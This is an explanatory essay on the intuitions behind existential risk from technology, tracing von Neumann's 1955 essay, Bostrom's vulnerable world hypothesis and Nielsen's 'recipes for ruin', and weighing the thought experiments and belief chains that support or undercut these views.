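# The intuitions behind existential risk from science and technology

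## The beliefs and where they come from

Existential risk is the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of its potential. For nearly all of history, the only serious sources of this risk were natural, such as a very large comet or asteroid hitting Earth. Since the mid-twentieth century, a number of scientists and philosophers have come to think that science and technology are now the larger source, and that progress will end in catastrophe unless societies change how they govern it. Other well-informed people find this hard to take seriously. Much of the disagreement is over linked beliefs about what technologies nature allows, who will be able to use them, and whether defences and institutions can keep up.

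### What counts as existential

The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would fare). An existential risk is at the extreme on both counts. Its bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

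Many terrible events fall short of this. Bostrom calls them global but endurable, and his examples include a severe worldwide recession, a world war with conventional weapons, and a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan might destroy the cities under attack, but he does not count it as existential because humanity could recover. An existential catastrophe also need not kill everyone. Bostrom includes futures in which people survive but can never develop into posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings. That part of the definition depends on particular values. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) recounts how academic research on the subject began with a transhumanist outlook. Readers who do not share the hope of radically enhancing human beings may define existential catastrophe differently, though nearly everybody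 would include extinction.

"Risk" here depends on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That was impossible, but Bostrom still calls the test the first man-made existential risk, because the people responsible had to act on what they knew.

The distinction between existential and endurable risks matters mostly because of how people learn. Societies learned to manage epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents by suffering them and adapting afterwards. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody able to adapt, so prevention has to work the first time.

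Writers on existential risk do not always keep to the strict definition. Bostrom's later "vulnerable world hypothesis" is roughly the idea that at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be devastated by default. The hypothesis concerns devastation rather than extinction, so a weapon that killed a billion people might support it and still leave humanity a future. Evidence that a technology could cause a vast catastrophe therefore does not by itself show that it could cause an existential one.

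### Von Neumann's essay of 1955

Naturalists could not think scientifically about human extinction until they accepted that any species could die out. Beard and Torres date that acceptance to Georges Cuvier's work on mammoth and mastodon bones around 1800. Novelists soon took up the theme, and in 1863 a character in a Jules Verne novel imagined that an enormous boiler would one day blow up the Earth. But scientists did not agree on a plausible way for humanity to destroy itself until nuclear weapons existed. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and prominent scientists including Albert Einstein warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race.

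Their warning was about one weapon, but in June of the same year John von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?* made a broader claim. Von Neumann was a mathematician who had worked on the atomic bomb and early computers, and he was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. The business magazine *Fortune* ran the essay in a series on what America would be like in 1980. According to The Free Press, the rest of the series was cheerful.

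His argument starts from the size of the Earth. Industry had brought cheaper energy, better means of control and faster communication. People mostly used these to carry out larger operations over wider areas, rather than to do the same work in less time, because human habits and reaction times set the pace. This created tensions, which could be relieved as long as there was new territory to spread into and larger political units to form. By 1955 the effects of technology were approaching the scale of the whole planet, and there was little room left to expand.

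The limit first appeared in war. Von Neumann thought that by 1940 even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small to survive a major military defeat, and that nuclear weapons would soon put every country in that position. Attack had also become faster than defence, so a minor invention in nuclear weaponry could now decide a war before anyone could devise a countermeasure.

Von Neumann thought that governments could not solve the problem by picking out the bad inventions, because helpful and harmful techniques are so closely related that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". His most developed example was control of the climate, which he expected within a few decades. He noted that industry's carbon dioxide might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and that people could alter local climates on purpose by spreading thin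 layers of dark material over ice, for an investment on the scale of a railway system. He thought that anyone who understood the atmosphere well enough to improve the weather would also understand it well enough to wage war with it.

He expected bans to fail too. Governments had come closest to such a separation with military secrecy, which held for perhaps half a decade. A ban would have to hold permanently, while every country had a competitive motive to break it. Only a worldwide authority could enforce one, and by the time such an authority existed, the nations would already have settled the conflicts that made the technology dangerous. He also thought a ban on invention was so foreign to industrial civilization that people would accept it only after the disaster.

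Von Neumann concluded that "for progress there is no cure" and that people could only make a long series of small, correct decisions. He ended hopefully, saying that the species had been through similar tests before and had come out of them "after varying amounts of trouble". He may have been gloomier in private. Bostrom relays a report that von Neumann was absolutely certain that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it.

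Several of the essay's forecasts failed. Energy did not become free, coal and oil are still used mainly as fuels and not as raw materials for the chemical industry, and nobody controls the climate. Von Neumann had warned that most first guesses about such changes turn out wrong, so these failures are only limited evidence against his general argument. But an argument that can hold even when its examples fail is hard to test, and later versions have the same problem.

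By the 1970s the idea had reached astronomy. In May 1978 Carl Sagan, in *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, asked why nobody had yet seen any sign of other civilizations. One possible answer was that they all destroy themselves early. Sagan called such despair "quite premature" because it rests on guesses about the intentions of beings far more advanced than ourselves. But he added that if a long and thorough search found nothing, self-destruction would be the most likely reason. In *Pale blue dot*, Sagan (1994) imagined that some civilizations limit what their members may do with science and technology and survive, while others perish. Von Neumann had described a crisis of the mid-twentieth century, whereas Sagan described a hazard that any technological species might have to pass through.

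### Nielsen's two curves

The actors in von Neumann's essay are states, but in more recent versions of the argument they are often individuals. The clearest of these versions comes from Michael Nielsen, a physicist known for his work on quantum computing. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) drew two curves that rise as humanity's understanding deepens. One shows how much good an ordinary person or small group can do with the available technology, and the other shows how much harm they can do. He then added a horizontal line at the level of harm that would be a catastrophe for all of humanity, and asked whether the harm curve will ever reach it.

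A "recipe for ruin" is Nielsen's term for a simple, cheap, easily followed procedure that would let a person or small group with ordinary education and resources do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen thinks people will probably discover one eventually if science continues under its present institutions.

The curves have no units and no data behind them. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) calls them "heuristic intuition pumps, not rigorous models". Nielsen has also raised the main objection to them, which is that individuals gained enormously in power over the past four centuries while interpersonal violence fell and life became much safer. Perhaps better norms, institutions and habits of cooperation have offset the extra power, so that the harm one person can do in practice has stayed roughly level. Nielsen speaks of a society's "supply of safety", and he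 thinks modern societies have provided it remarkably well.

He doubts whether they can go on doing so. Nielsen (2023), in *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*, describes the usual process as a feedback loop in which a worse threat brings a stronger response, as happened with the treaties that protect the ozone layer. He does not see how that loop could be enough against a very powerful technology that individuals can easily make. This reply is somewhat persuasive, because the long decline in violence is good evidence that most people can live together peacefully but much weaker evidence about a situation in which one exception would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

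Nielsen defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that can rapidly learn to do far better than an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such a system might speed up discovery in general and so bend both curves sharply. Without that prospect, he writes, he would probably leave the concern to future generations. An ASI might also become a threat itself, but Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the main danger is the power the technology confers, and that people who dwell on rogue machines misidentify it. For example, a perfectly obedient system would still be dangerous if it served a doomsday cult.

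### Two meanings of "bundle of intuitions"

Nielsen does not claim to have proved that recipes for ruin exist. He suspects that whether people find them plausible depends on their "bundles of intuition", the hunches they develop over thousands of hours of training in a field. In his view, physicists and chemists acquire a feeling for how much potential is hidden in matter, and economists acquire a feeling for scarcity.

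The phrase can also refer to the beliefs themselves, as a set. Anyone can write down and dispute a belief, whatever their training, whereas a hunch in Nielsen's sense is a habit of judgement that its owner may be unable to explain.

Nielsen accepts that sceptics may reasonably ask for more than hunches. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein approached President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they brought detailed claims about which materials would undergo fission and why. Nielsen sees three obstacles to doing the same for ASI. If people can already describe a route to disaster, finding it did not take a superhuman mind. A strong enough warning would probably change what people do, and so avert the outcome. And the most direct proof would be a convincing plan for extinction, which responsible people are reluctant to work out or share. These obstacles are real, but they also make the claim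 that ASI poses an existential risk very hard to refute, and a sceptic may fairly count that against it. The way forward is to break the claim into smaller ones that can be tested against evidence.

### The seven beliefs

The list below is an arrangement of what von Neumann, Bostrom and Nielsen argue. None of them set it out in this form.

1. Deep understanding brings helpful and harmful powers together, and nobody can cleanly separate them (the dual-use belief).
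2. Nature allows destructive technologies that nobody yet suspects (the hidden-danger belief).
3. Progress puts destructive power within reach of ever smaller and poorer groups (the wider-access belief).
4. Attacking is easier than defending, and new defences arrive late (the attack-advantage belief).
5. Among many people or states able to cause a catastrophe, some will do so, through malice, rivalry or error (the willing-user belief).
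6. Nobody can reliably prevent or undo dangerous discoveries, and institutions adapt more slowly than technology changes (the no-brakes belief).
7. Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about its future (the weak-reassurance belief).

The three authors rely on different beliefs from the list. Von Neumann gives a full argument for the dual-use, attack-advantage and no-brakes beliefs. He says little about wider access except that more countries will acquire destructive weapons. He rejects the weak-reassurance belief, since past survival is his best reason for hope.

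In 2002 Bostrom wrote that it would be foolish to feel confident of having anticipated every significant risk. He pointed out that molecular nanotechnology, unlike nuclear weapons, would need neither rare isotopes nor large factories that inspectors could spot, and that a destructive version looked considerably easier to develop than a defence against it. In *The vulnerable world hypothesis* (2019), he added that do-it-yourself biology tools might let anybody with basic training kill millions. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would destroy civilization even at great personal sacrifice. He also argues that a weapon that gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first could push ordinary governments into an arms race.

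Nielsen contributes mainly to the dual-use and hidden-danger beliefs. The physics that helped lead to the transistor and to many medical advances also led to the hydrogen bomb, and he doubts that anyone could have had the one without the other. He points out that a few decades before Hiroshima, it would have sounded absurd that someone could destroy a city by bringing together in the right way two inert lumps of material, each small enough for one person to carry. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) argues that a catastrophe could be really easy to cause and still not have happened by accident, because only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange matter have arisen by chance, whereas a person who understands the chemistry can look for the dangerous ones directly.

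Bostrom and Nielsen hold the no-brakes belief less strongly than von Neumann, and both think society has some influence over which technologies it develops. Bostrom doubts that the world can deliberately give up technologies, but he thinks it could speed up protective ones relative to dangerous ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. Nielsen notes that people will never invent most possible technologies, so it matters which ones a society chooses to pursue.

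### How the beliefs fit together

Four of the beliefs combine into an argument that a dangerous technology will be used. They are that a destructive technology is possible (hidden danger), that many people will have access to it (wider access), that defences will not stop it (attack advantage), and that somebody will set it off (willing user). Two more beliefs concern the obvious ways to prevent this. They are that a society cannot pursue only the harmless parts of science (dual use) and that it cannot halt the dangerous parts (no brakes). The last, weak reassurance, is a reply to the objection that people have made such predictions for generations and humanity is still here.

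It is easy to overestimate how likely a long chain is. If each of the four links had an even chance and they were independent, the whole chain would have a one in sixteen chance of holding. But the links are not independent. As access widens, the number of possible users grows, and so does the chance that at least one of them is willing. Dangers and defences also depend on each other. A pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless in another that is already immune, and long-range missiles are less of a threat if an effective shield came first. Nielsen reserves the term "dominant" for recipes for ruin that would be extremely hard to defend against whatever the circumstances. The chain also has to hold for only one of all the technologies that people ever develop.

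Not every belief is essential to the argument. Without the weak-reassurance belief, a long record of survival would lower the estimate of danger, but less so for technologies that did not exist during most of that record. Without the dual-use belief, governments could in principle identify the harmful branches of research, but they would still need a way to stop them. The argument can also do without the wider-access belief, because states can destroy a great deal by themselves, as von Neumann assumed in his essay. It can do without the hidden-danger belief if known technologies are dangerous enough. Dropping both of these last two beliefs weakens the argument more, because the remaining danger is from known weapons held by governments. That danger is serious but fairly stable, so it gives no reason to think that progress itself leads to ruin.

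The case depends much more on the other three. If defences reliably kept pace, new weapons would cause endurable harm at worst. If nobody ever used a catastrophic technology, even by mistake, its existence would not matter. And if societies could reliably stop dangerous work, they could survive in a world full of hidden dangers, though the dual-use belief implies that they would give up benefits too. Of the three, the willing-user belief is the hardest to deny, since it covers accidents and rivalry as well as malice. A sceptic has more room to dispute that attack has the advantage over defence, or that societies cannot reliably stop dangerous work.

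The beliefs call for different kinds of evidence. Thought experiments about cheap weapons of mass destruction can show that a hidden danger is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Formal models can calculate how access, defence and time combine once someone supplies the numbers. Case histories show how often discoveries have turned out more dangerous than their makers expected. Records of attacks and failed attempts, and trials in which novices attempt laboratory work, provide evidence on wider access and willing users. Studies of AI in research bear on how fast all of this might change. Survival statistics test the weak-reassurance belief, and the history of bans, treaties and safety measures tests the no-brakes belief. Surveys of experts and forecasters can show who holds these beliefs and how strongly, but are a poor guide to whether the beliefs are true.

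## Thought experiments about cheap means of mass destruction

Nobody has yet found a recipe for ruin, so people who suspect that one exists have to argue partly from imagined cases. Bostrom and Nielsen have worked out some of the most detailed. Their cases mainly concern the hidden-danger belief, that nature allows destructive technologies nobody yet suspects.

### The urn and the "easy nukes" story

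Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a huge urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or technology. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, or beneficial, and others have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, since nobody can un-invent anything. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

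To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom changes one fact about physics. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He supposes instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and some glass. He then imagines how the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have tried to prevent disaster.

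Szilard first tries to keep the idea secret by getting other physicists to stop publishing, but few will agree unless he explains why, and explaining spreads the idea. Even if they all keep quiet, physics still advances, and before long any inventive science student can work out the method.

Next, Szilard and Albert Einstein persuade the US government to ban nuclear physics outside a few secure laboratories. The government cannot say what the ban is for. It closes the university physics departments, and the unemployed physicists try to guess the reason. Some guess correctly and tell their friends. Laboratory staff accidentally reveal details, spies carry the secret abroad, and foreign scientists discover it for themselves.

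The remaining option is to control the materials. Once a few cities had blown up, there might be enough political will to confiscate every battery and pane of glass, but people would hide some of them, and no modern economy can do without metal. Bostrom's optimistic ending is a society without glass or electricity, in which the police raid homes and execute people on the spot for owning banned materials. In his pessimistic ending, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build one. Even then, the survivors would remember the method, and the danger would return as soon as their descendants relearned how to make glass and generate electricity.

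The story is a good counterexample to the assumption that governments could always cope. But Bostrom chose the details so that every countermeasure would fail. The materials are everywhere, the method is simple, and one person can use it alone. If any of these details were different, governments would have a way to intervene, as they do in reality by controlling fissile material. So the story supports the no-brakes belief for one kind of technology, but it gives no reason to think that a technology of that kind is possible.

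The energy a nuclear weapon releases is not the main reason it is expensive. Nielsen calculates that a kiloton of explosive yield, a little over four trillion joules, would cost roughly $50,000 if bought as electricity. Some real weapons cost less per kiloton, and he puts the American B83 bomb at about $8,000, including research and testing. A much cheaper bomb would therefore not violate conservation of energy, though other laws of physics might still rule it out.

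### What the hypothesis states

Bostrom first describes the vulnerable world hypothesis as the idea that the urn contains at least one black ball. His more exact version is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has moved far enough away from what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This is roughly the condition of the world today, and it has three features:

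1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when countries think their vital security interests are at stake.
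3. People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few (the apocalyptic residual) would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting more than a decade. Today 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, this is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The economic threshold is also far beyond anything yet experienced, since world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom set the threshold for devastation below extinction because he wanted to know when a danger would be bad enough to justify drastic changes in how people are governed.

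The exact version is a stronger claim than the urn version, because an urn could contain a black ball that nobody ever draws. Bostrom writes that if research continues, people will eventually draw it. That follows only if they draw a large share of the balls, and Nielsen thinks they will never invent most possible technologies. If he is right, the risk depends on how common black balls are and how easy they are to reach. If one ball in a million is black and people draw at random, the chance that they have drawn a black ball is about 1 per cent after ten thousand draws and about 63 per cent after a million. Nobody knows the real proportion, or even what should count as one draw.

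Invention is also not random, and Bostrom suggests several changes that would make the urn more realistic. The balls might have textures that give clues to their colour, so that researchers could sometimes tell in advance that a line of work was dangerous. Elastic bands might join some of the balls, so that pulling one out brings others with it. Some balls would lie behind others, since a society is unlikely to have jet planes while it still uses flint axes. Many competing hands would reach in at once. Differential technology development would make no sense without some clues to colour, because nobody can favour protective technologies if every colour is a complete surprise.

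### Four kinds of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to make devastation extremely likely. The easier the act is, the less damage each instance has to do for the total to be devastating. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks the great majority of cities might survive. If a similar team could release a disease that killed billions, civilization would probably last only a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

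These thought experiments rely heavily on the belief that some people would be willing to use such a weapon. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so whatever the penalty, which would mean more than 8,000 people worldwide. He also argues that halving their number would reduce the risk by only about 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many willing people it would take to devastate civilization. The number might be one, hundreds or many thousands, and he treats each tenfold range as roughly equally likely. Halving the group prevents the devastation only if the number required lies between the group's new size and its old one. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two covers about 0.3 of a tenfold range. If the uncertainty spans three such ranges, the chance that halving makes the difference is about 10 per cent, and if it spans six, about 5 per cent.

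The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, is more hopeful about this group. He points out that its membership is not fixed and proposes that totalitarian governments and ideologies radicalize a significant part of it. If so, policies that limited totalitarianism would leave fewer people willing to destroy civilization. He argues that even a partial reduction would gain time, and that most plans for mass destruction probably need a minimum number of people working together. His main example is a fictional character, from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so the proposal is still a conjecture about real extremists.

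In a Type-2a vulnerability, the danger comes from a few powerful actors with ordinary motives. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, each superpower had submarines that could survive an attack and retaliate, which gave the other side a strong reason not to attack. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were very hard to detect. The side that struck first would then have escaped largely unharmed, or at least would have believed so. Even if both governments preferred peace, fear of the other could have driven either of them to attack.

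A Type-2b vulnerability arises when a great many actors each do a little damage. Bostrom's example is a world in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No single driver or factory owner could cause the disaster, but all of them would have ordinary reasons to contribute to it. Bostrom suspects that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of annual income might tempt half the world's population to contribute.

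The remaining category, Type-0, covers pure accidents. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. A disaster counts as Type-0 only if it comes from bad luck and not from rivalry, meaning that the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they had coordinated properly, because they believed the benefits outweighed the risks.

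Only a Type-1 vulnerability requires a cheap weapon. Someone could think recipes for ruin impossible and still accept Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis because of arms races or pollution. Nielsen often uses the hypothesis in a narrower sense, to mean that simple and inexpensive recipes for ruin exist. An argument that no such recipes exist is therefore an argument against Nielsen's version but only part of an argument against Bostrom's.

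### Questions for an oracle

Bostrom's main stories depend on changing some fact about physics, technology or the climate. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, asks about the world as it is. He imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is an easy recipe with which a bright teenager, given $10,000 and a month, could build a device that would destroy the world without arousing suspicion. In another version, he asks for the lowest possible cost of such a device. He also asks whether any arrangement of 1,000 protons, neutrons and electrons would destroy the world if someone made it.

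An obvious objection is that so few particles could not hold enough energy. Nielsen removed that limit by asking on Twitter what would happen if a single electron with an energy of 10<sup>60</sup> electron volts hit the Earth. People with relevant physics expertise disagreed, perhaps because a good answer may need a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists do not yet have. But he admits that this version is a bit like cheating, since the electron supplies all the destructive energy. His more interesting question is about a low-energy arrangement that is easy to make. Such an arrangement could still be dangerous, because a small trigger can start a process sustained by what is already there, as a match can in a dry forest.

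Nielsen uses the oracle to separate the question of whether a recipe for ruin exists from the question of whether anyone could discover it, which people often confuse. Whether one exists depends on the laws of nature and on what people can already make or buy. Arguments about artificial superintelligence often stall because one side assumes that the machine could do almost anything and the other finds this absurd. With an oracle, people can discuss whether a recipe exists without agreeing on what a machine could do.

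Nielsen accepts that the answer might be yes to the first question and no to the second, because even an AI system far more intelligent than any human would be far from knowing everything. He still suspects that such a system could find a recipe for ruin, but the oracle thought experiment provides no evidence for this, because nobody can consult an oracle.

### Ice-nine and the argument from chance

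One candidate for the oracle is ice-nine, from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. It is an imaginary form of water that is solid at room temperature and turns any liquid water it touches into more ice-nine. A single crystal in the sea would freeze all the oceans and wipe out humanity and much other life. This would take very little energy, because ice-nine and liquid water contain similar amounts of energy.

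The standard rebuttal is that chance would already have produced ice-nine if it were possible. The oceans contain an enormous number of water molecules, which constantly jostle into new arrangements. If any of those arrangements could seed ice-nine, one would have formed long ago and the oceans would now be solid. They are liquid, so ice-nine is probably impossible.

Nielsen thinks this is a good reason not to expect ice-nine to form by chance in the next thousand years, but a poor reason to think that nobody could design it. The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of molecules, so random trials could have missed almost all of them. As a rough calculation, the oceans hold about 5 × 10<sup>46</sup> water molecules. If each had changed its position relative to its neighbours a trillion times a second for four billion years, there would have been about 10<sup>76</sup>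 trials. Suppose that a seed required 100 molecules, each in the right one of ten possible positions. There would then be 10<sup>100</sup> arrangements, and the trials would have covered about one in 10<sup>24</sup> of them. Someone who understood water well enough could look for the right arrangement directly.

The calculation makes Nielsen's reply look stronger than it is, because molecules do not arrange themselves completely at random. They tend to settle into stable patterns, which is why ordinary ice forms so easily. If ice-nine were much more stable than liquid water, the same tendency would have made it more likely to form by chance. The argument from chance is therefore fairly good against a simple crystal but much weaker against an intricate device or organism. Nielsen does not think ice-nine is likely either.

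Nielsen finds a partial precedent for ice-nine in the Great Oxidation, about 2.4 billion years ago, when microbes that copied themselves using only sunlight for power changed the whole planet. At the time, the atmosphere contained only traces of oxygen. Some cyanobacteria evolved a form of photosynthesis that released oxygen, which was poisonous to many other organisms. Nielsen writes that the result was very likely a mass extinction.

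In other ways the precedent is weak. The change was very slow, and it benefited the life that now depends on oxygen. The precedent also fits awkwardly with Nielsen's reply about design, because this kind of photosynthesis evolved through random mutation and natural selection. The case is good evidence that small things can have planetary effects, but Nielsen's argument also requires dangers that have never arisen in nature.

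The magnesium planet, which Nielsen made up, is closer to what he needs. It has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and is covered in magnesium sand. A thin, inert layer of magnesium oxide coats each grain, left over from a time when the air held a little oxygen. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one and have no reason to think fire is possible. Then a chemist makes some oxygen and an intense spark. The magnesium burns so hot that it breaks down the surrounding carbon dioxide, releasing more oxygen. The fire spreads across the sands and consumes everything in its path.

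On this planet the only real barrier to catastrophe is ignorance of chemistry, so the inhabitants would be wrong to find a long and peaceful history reassuring. Nielsen says he has made only a few basic checks of the chemistry and has not done the detailed calculations. Another problem is that lightning or a meteorite might have ignited the sand long before any chemist did. The example works only if the trigger is easy for a chemist to make but unlikely to arise naturally. Many human inventions meet that condition, but it is not obvious that a hot spark and a little oxygen do.

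### The friendly world hypothesis

Nielsen calls a rough converse of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis the "friendly world hypothesis". One formulation is that people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He chose not to define it as the exact negation of Bostrom's hypothesis because he wanted a position that was interesting in itself and left room for others in between. For example, someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that such capabilities will arrive holds neither view.

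As worded, both hypotheses could be true. Suppose a future technology made it almost certain that a fifth of humanity would die, and that the survivors then rebuilt. That would meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but civilization would not have ended. People debating whether the world is friendly or vulnerable should therefore first agree on how bad an outcome they mean.

Nielsen says that he implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life. On that view, societies should pursue basic science aggressively and restrict only particular harmful uses, such as leaded petrol or asbestos. He thinks the belief made sense when even medium-scale destruction was very difficult, and that many people still hold it simply because they started with it. He is right that a default can be wrong, but a long record of beneficial science also supports this one, and thought experiments about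 imagined planets cannot negate that evidence.

### From possibility to probability

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The thought experiments give some support to that second claim by undermining several quick arguments for safety, such as that a world-ending device would need vast amounts of energy, or that chance would already have produced it. But undermining arguments for safety is different from providing evidence of danger. Someone who puts the chance of a recipe for ruin at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at nine in ten could both accept all the thought experiments described so far.

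*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) discusses "Pascal's mugging", a problem in which a great many improbable hypotheses with enormous stakes could dominate rational decision-making. Before letting any one of these hypotheses sway a decision, people need at least a lower bound on its probability, and they need to compare it with other hypotheses that have similar or higher expected losses. The thought experiments do not provide that lower bound, however vivid they are.

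The same gap affects the policy debate. Much of the published criticism of Bostrom concerns the surveillance and global governance that he thinks might be needed to stabilize a vulnerable world. In a discussion of the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, one commenter defends him on the grounds that his argument is conditional. Bostrom wrote that the strength of the reason for such measures is "roughly proportional to the probability" that the hypothesis is true. Ćirković likewise thinks that Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, partly misunderstood Bostrom, whose measures become more drastic only as the threat grows. This defence is fair to Bostrom, but it makes the missing probability more important, since the strength of the case for his measures depends on it.

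Physics can sometimes test whether an imagined catastrophe could happen. The fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere began as a thought experiment, which Emil Konopinski and his colleagues then analysed using well-established principles. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* describes their work as a fairly definitive refutation. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said later that the calculated chance of catastrophe was slightly below his limit for going ahead, three in a million. According to the same paper, it is hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. The physicists had good reasons to think the atmosphere would not ignite, but those reasons did not give a precise probability.

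Bostrom stresses, in discussing particle experiments, that an analysis can look sound and still contain a mistake. Suppose that physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, and that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their analysis is wrong. If the chance of disaster would be more than one in a million when the analysis is wrong, most of the risk comes from the possible mistake. This is a reason to have other people check the work and not to take very small numbers literally, though not a reason to think that any particular experiment is dangerous.

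For most hidden dangers, there is no specific mechanism to analyse. Ćirković attributes this partly to the urn metaphor, which he considers too crude a model of real technology. He adds that luck is notoriously difficult to prove in science, so Bostrom's statement that humanity has "just been lucky" needs more support than the metaphor can provide. He also finds the phrase "technological development continues" ambiguous, because development can continue in many directions, under more or less control. A society that steered its research well might keep inventing without ever attaining the dangerous capabilities.

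Ćirković proposes mapping the space of possible technologies, including how each depends on others, so that people can see where the dangerous ones lie before drawing them from the urn. He compares this to how a good car mechanic knows which groups of parts are likely to fail without knowing every detail of every part. Engineers already make such maps for particular industries, and he argues that technology suits mapping because engineers develop it in steps that they can explain.

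The proposal is most promising for technologies a few steps ahead of current ones. It is weakest for the most surprising discoveries, which are the least connected to existing knowledge and are where the hidden-danger belief is strongest. Ćirković acknowledges this and replies that experts have often been wrong to call things impossible, so sceptics should have to prove that the map cannot be made. But experts' past failures to foresee what was possible are also a reason to doubt that they could draw the map. A good map of the black balls would also be dangerous because, as Bostrom notes, risk assessment can itself reveal information that helps people do harm.

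### How vulnerable, rather than whether

The vulnerable world hypothesis is also hard to test. It concerns all the technologies that people might ever develop, so no number of harmless inventions could refute it. A cheap device that wiped out humanity would be strong evidence against a friendly world, but Nielsen points out that even this would not prove the disaster had been nearly inevitable. The hypothesis also matters most before any such disaster has happened. He concludes that people can still judge it more or less plausible from what they know about fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics, all of which would have been hard to predict. That judgement depends largely on how typical those cases are, which thought experiments cannot establish.

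A second difficulty is that danger depends on surroundings and on the order of inventions, as the examples of immunity and missile shields showed. Fire is manageable on Earth partly because people have fire-retardant materials, fire brigades and building codes, but Nielsen suggests that with much more oxygen in the atmosphere, it might come close to being a recipe for ruin. So knowing all the laws of physics would not be enough to tell which balls are black. Bostrom allows for this by describing vulnerabilities as opening and closing. In his story, the danger begins when someone discovers the easy bomb and ends if people later find an affordable way to stop it from doing unacceptable damage. If inventions regularly led to defenses against their own dangers, most such periods might be short.

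A thought experiment also makes less sense if people could not have existed in the world it imagines. Bostrom concedes that if the climate had been as sensitive to carbon dioxide as in his example, human civilization could probably never have arisen, because the much higher levels in the distant past would have disrupted the evolution of complex life. He suggests a more realistic version involving an artificial gas that does not occur naturally in significant amounts. The "easy nukes" story may have a similar weakness. If ordinary metal exploded so readily, physics would have to differ from ours in other ways too, and people might never have existed to discover it. This objection is weaker against a counterfactual about a new substance than against one that changes the behaviour of materials that have existed for billions of years.

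By February 2026 Nielsen had decided that it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether the hypothesis is true, since vulnerability changes as technology and institutions change. In 1900, he writes, the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, though maintaining the threat took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He believes that by 2026 bioengineering had plausibly enabled smaller groups to cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost.

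This question is easier to connect to evidence. Researchers can study how much an attack would cost, how many people could carry it out, how quickly defences would arrive, and whether any of these is improving or worsening. The answer can also differ between technologies, so a country might be well protected against stolen nuclear material but poorly protected against a new disease. Nielsen's three dates are still broad judgements rather than measurements, and the last is the most open to dispute. But someone who disagrees with him about 2026 can say which facts would settle the matter, which is much harder for a hypothesis about every technology people will ever invent.

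## Formal models of access, defence and cumulative risk

How vulnerable the world is depends on how many people could cause a catastrophe, how many of them would try, and how often they would succeed. Multiplying the three gives a yearly hazard:

yearly hazard = people with access × share who would try in a year × chance that an attempt succeeds

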